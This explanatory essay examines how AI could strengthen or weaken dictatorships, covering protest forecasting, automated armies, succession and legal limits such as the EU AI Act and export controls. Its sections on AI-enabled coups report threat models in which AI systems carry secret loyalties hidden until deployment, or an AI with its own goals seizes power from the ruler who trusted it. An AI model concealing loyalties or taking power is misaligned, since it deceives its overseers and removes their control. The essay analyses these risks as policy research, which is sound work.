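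*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) describes how China's government already uses technology to monitor its own officials. But plotters in high office know how the state watches people and can take precautions. The people who run the monitoring system are also insiders and could join a plot.

It is unclear whether digital repression has made dictatorships last longer so far. Of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that the survivors used significantly more digital repression than those that fell. But *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, by the same three researchers, reports that the link between digital repression and durability is small and statistically insignificant. They found better evidence that digital repression is associated with a lower risk of protest.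 It is also associated with more torture and imprisonment, so dictators seem to use it alongside violence rather than as a substitute.

### Who carries out the orders

A ruler who can predict a protest still needs people willing to stop it. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh knew where the crowds in Dhaka were going, but her soldiers would not shoot them. Iran's government survived in 2026 because enough of its forces fired on protesters.

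*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways security forces restrain a government. Soldiers and police may overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Amodei makes the same point about today's autocracies, which need people to carry out their orders. Most people will only go so far, a limit that machines might not have.

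A rough calculation suggests that replacing soldiers with machines may protect a ruler more than forecasting unrest would. If a country has a 5 per cent chance of a mass uprising each year, and a 40 per cent chance that its soldiers would then refuse to shoot, a ruler who falls whenever they refuse has a 2 per cent chance of falling to an uprising each year. A forecasting system that let him prevent half of all uprisings would cut this to 1 per cent. Replacing the soldiers with machines that failed to obey only 2 per cent of the time would cut it to 0.1 per cent, even without forecasting. Many people would also stay at home if they knew that the machines would fire.

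Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their main subject is how a few people, or even one, could seize power, including in a democracy. They identify three ways in which AI could make this easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would conceal until after the army had adopted them.
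- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

The first of these matters most for a dictator who is already in office, because he can order the change. He might not have to automate his whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes would lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Once in control, a ruler could also replace the people who had helped him.

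Davidson and colleagues say that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. They also don't expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because they expect pressure to make military systems follow the law. They worry that this pressure would weaken in a crisis. A head of state could insist that he commands the armed forces, and engineers might train the machines to obey both him and the law without specifying which takes priority.

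Armies may also be slow to automate. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks, including technical problems, cultural inertia, industrial challenges, testing requirements and oversight. A dictator could ignore some of these, such as oversight, but would still need factories to build drones and people to keep them working.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. It points out that AI agents do not fear punishment or feel devotion to a cause, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. It adds that AI would put people out of work, leaving the regime with more disaffected citizens. The point about loyalty is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler wants soldiers to be loyal so that they will obey, and a machine that obeyed reliably would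 not need to feel loyalty.

The ruler's main difficulty is knowing whether the AI will obey. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they could not easily use people to keep it under control. An AI system with goals of its own could then take power. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup might succeed only until an AI did this. That would end the ruler's control without returning power to the public.

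A dictator with an automated army would also have to trust its engineers. Most of the thousands of soldiers in a human army would have to turn against him before he lost control. With an automated army, he might depend on the few people who could change its software, and the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could work against him as easily as for him. Automation could therefore make a ruler more vulnerable to a small plot even as it reduces the danger from a mass uprising.

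### Succession and foreign rivals

Even a ruler with a perfectly obedient army will eventually die, but Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. This might solve the problem Caplan thought most important, because a reformer like Gorbachev could not change much if AI systems kept enforcing his predecessor's orders.

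But the founder would have to decide who could alter the machines' instructions. If nobody could, he could not correct his own mistakes. If he kept that power for himself, his successors might gain it and use it to change course.

Caplan thought freer and richer countries were another major check on totalitarian rule, because senior officials who saw them lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind and might eventually be conquered. AI may also weaken this check, because a closed country that used AI for much of its research would need foreign ideas less. Amodei adds that a balance of power between countries would not necessarily protect the people inside them, since several powers could each be too strong to conquer and still repress their own populations.

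In 2008, Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. His guess fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one is left. The 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on whether anywhere remained outside the regime's control.

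### Which obstacles better AI would remove

Anastasopoulos and Lian believe rulers will keep making serious mistakes however good AI becomes, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and citizens and officials distort the data. Better AI will probably help with some of these problems more than others.

As error rates fall, rulers will face a milder version of the calibration dilemma, the choice between flagging too many innocent people and missing too many opponents. This applies mainly to events that happen often enough for a system to learn from, such as activists arranging a meeting. National uprisings will remain rare, so forecasters will have few examples for training or testing a model. Christopher Rauh of ConflictForecast told DW that a model needs a lot of historical data, preferably going back well over a decade.

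Anastasopoulos and Lian relate people's changing behaviour to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If police search for the word "march", organisers will write "picnic" instead. A list of keywords might miss this for months, but a language model could probably infer the real meaning from the rest of the conversation, such as a plan to meet outside the interior ministry at midnight. Coded language will therefore protect people less as models improve. Meeting in person without a phone will still work against software that reads messages, but it makes strangers harder to reach.

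Better AI will also make a central government less dependent on local officials' reports, but it can't recover complaints that frightened people never made.

The hardest obstacle to prediction is that many people, like the Iranians Kurzman studied, have not decided what they will do. Future AI might predict fairly well how a population would react to, say, a video of a police killing, and then update its forecast within minutes of the event. Nobody has shown whether this is possible for an uprising.

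Rulers also have to listen to what they are told. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to share bad news. An AI adviser could report news that people are afraid to share. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", named after the nineteenth-century German statesman, that could help a ruler plan every part of a strategy for keeping power. Such advice could prevent many of the errors that Treisman found behind past transitions to democracy, although a ruler who punishes honest ministers may also prefer software that flatters him.

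Citizens will have AI too, and it might help them resist a regime. Caplan recalls that photocopiers and fax machines helped people in communist countries learn about the outside world and organise resistance. But Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could counter a government's AI, and that ordinary people would not have it. If he is right, the outcome depends more on who controls the most powerful AI than on how good AI becomes.

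### What existing limits cover

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal limits on prediction. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It also bans systems that infer people's political opinions from their faces or other biometric data. Since August 2025, companies that break these rules have been liable to fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

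The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three main exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

These rules would stop European police from scoring people as the Tianjin system does if the score predicted whether someone would commit a crime and was based only on their personal characteristics. They don't stop anyone from forecasting protests, because a forecast of a march in Lyon on Saturday doesn't predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. Police may also use facial recognition on recordings after a protest, subject to other conditions. The Act exempts systems used only for national security and doesn't prevent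 European companies from selling banned systems abroad.

European human rights law protects protesters more directly. Nikolay Glukhin, the lone demonstrator whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. As Anastasopoulos and Lian explain, Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022, but the judges could still decide a complaint about earlier events. The ruling requires strict legal safeguards for facial recognition but does not ban it, and it sets a precedent for the countries that still accept the court's authority. Russia refuses to carry out such judgments, so the ruling gives Russian protesters little protection.

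Export controls can affect governments that ignore foreign courts. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei considers this perhaps the most important measure available, because China is several years behind in producing the best chips in large numbers. He also has a commercial interest in the controls, since his company competes with Chinese developers. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip, case by case. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for tighter controls and supported two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

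Chip controls are better at slowing the development of the most powerful AI than at preventing surveillance. A government could read a population's messages with a small model on older chips, and China makes its own cameras. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian governments by 2020. Companies in democracies have sold such tools too. American firms, for example, exported facial recognition to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) calls on democracies to restrict exports of surveillance technology and to require human rights checks throughout the AI supply chain.

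OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models for surveillance and for predicting who will commit crimes. In October 2025, OpenAI announced it had banned several ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs and other people whom the police considered high-risk.

A ban like this works only while the user needs that company's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer knowing, and Chinese police already use DeepSeek. Governments can also pressure developers. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

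ConflictForecast's decision not to publish protest forecasts is a smaller limit of the same kind. Rauh told DW that protests can be a healthy expression of democracy and that a government might use the forecasts to crack down. Withholding them keeps a ready-made product from governments that lack the skill to build one, but it has little effect on a government with its own data scientists, because the EMBERS researchers have described their methods in detail and a general-purpose language model can forecast protests without any special system.

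Most of these limits concern prediction and surveillance, but automated enforcement may do more to keep a ruler in power. Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for police use. Any that the army used abroad would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and a legal review panel or the courts might control an "off switch". He would also stop the government from buying people's data from private companies for mass analysis, which US law allows.

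Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers, and auditors to check it for secret loyalties. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expect other powerful people to resist, since they could be the next victims. Democracies therefore have a reason to adopt such rules before they automate their armies, but nobody can impose them on a leader who already controls the courts, the legislature and the army.
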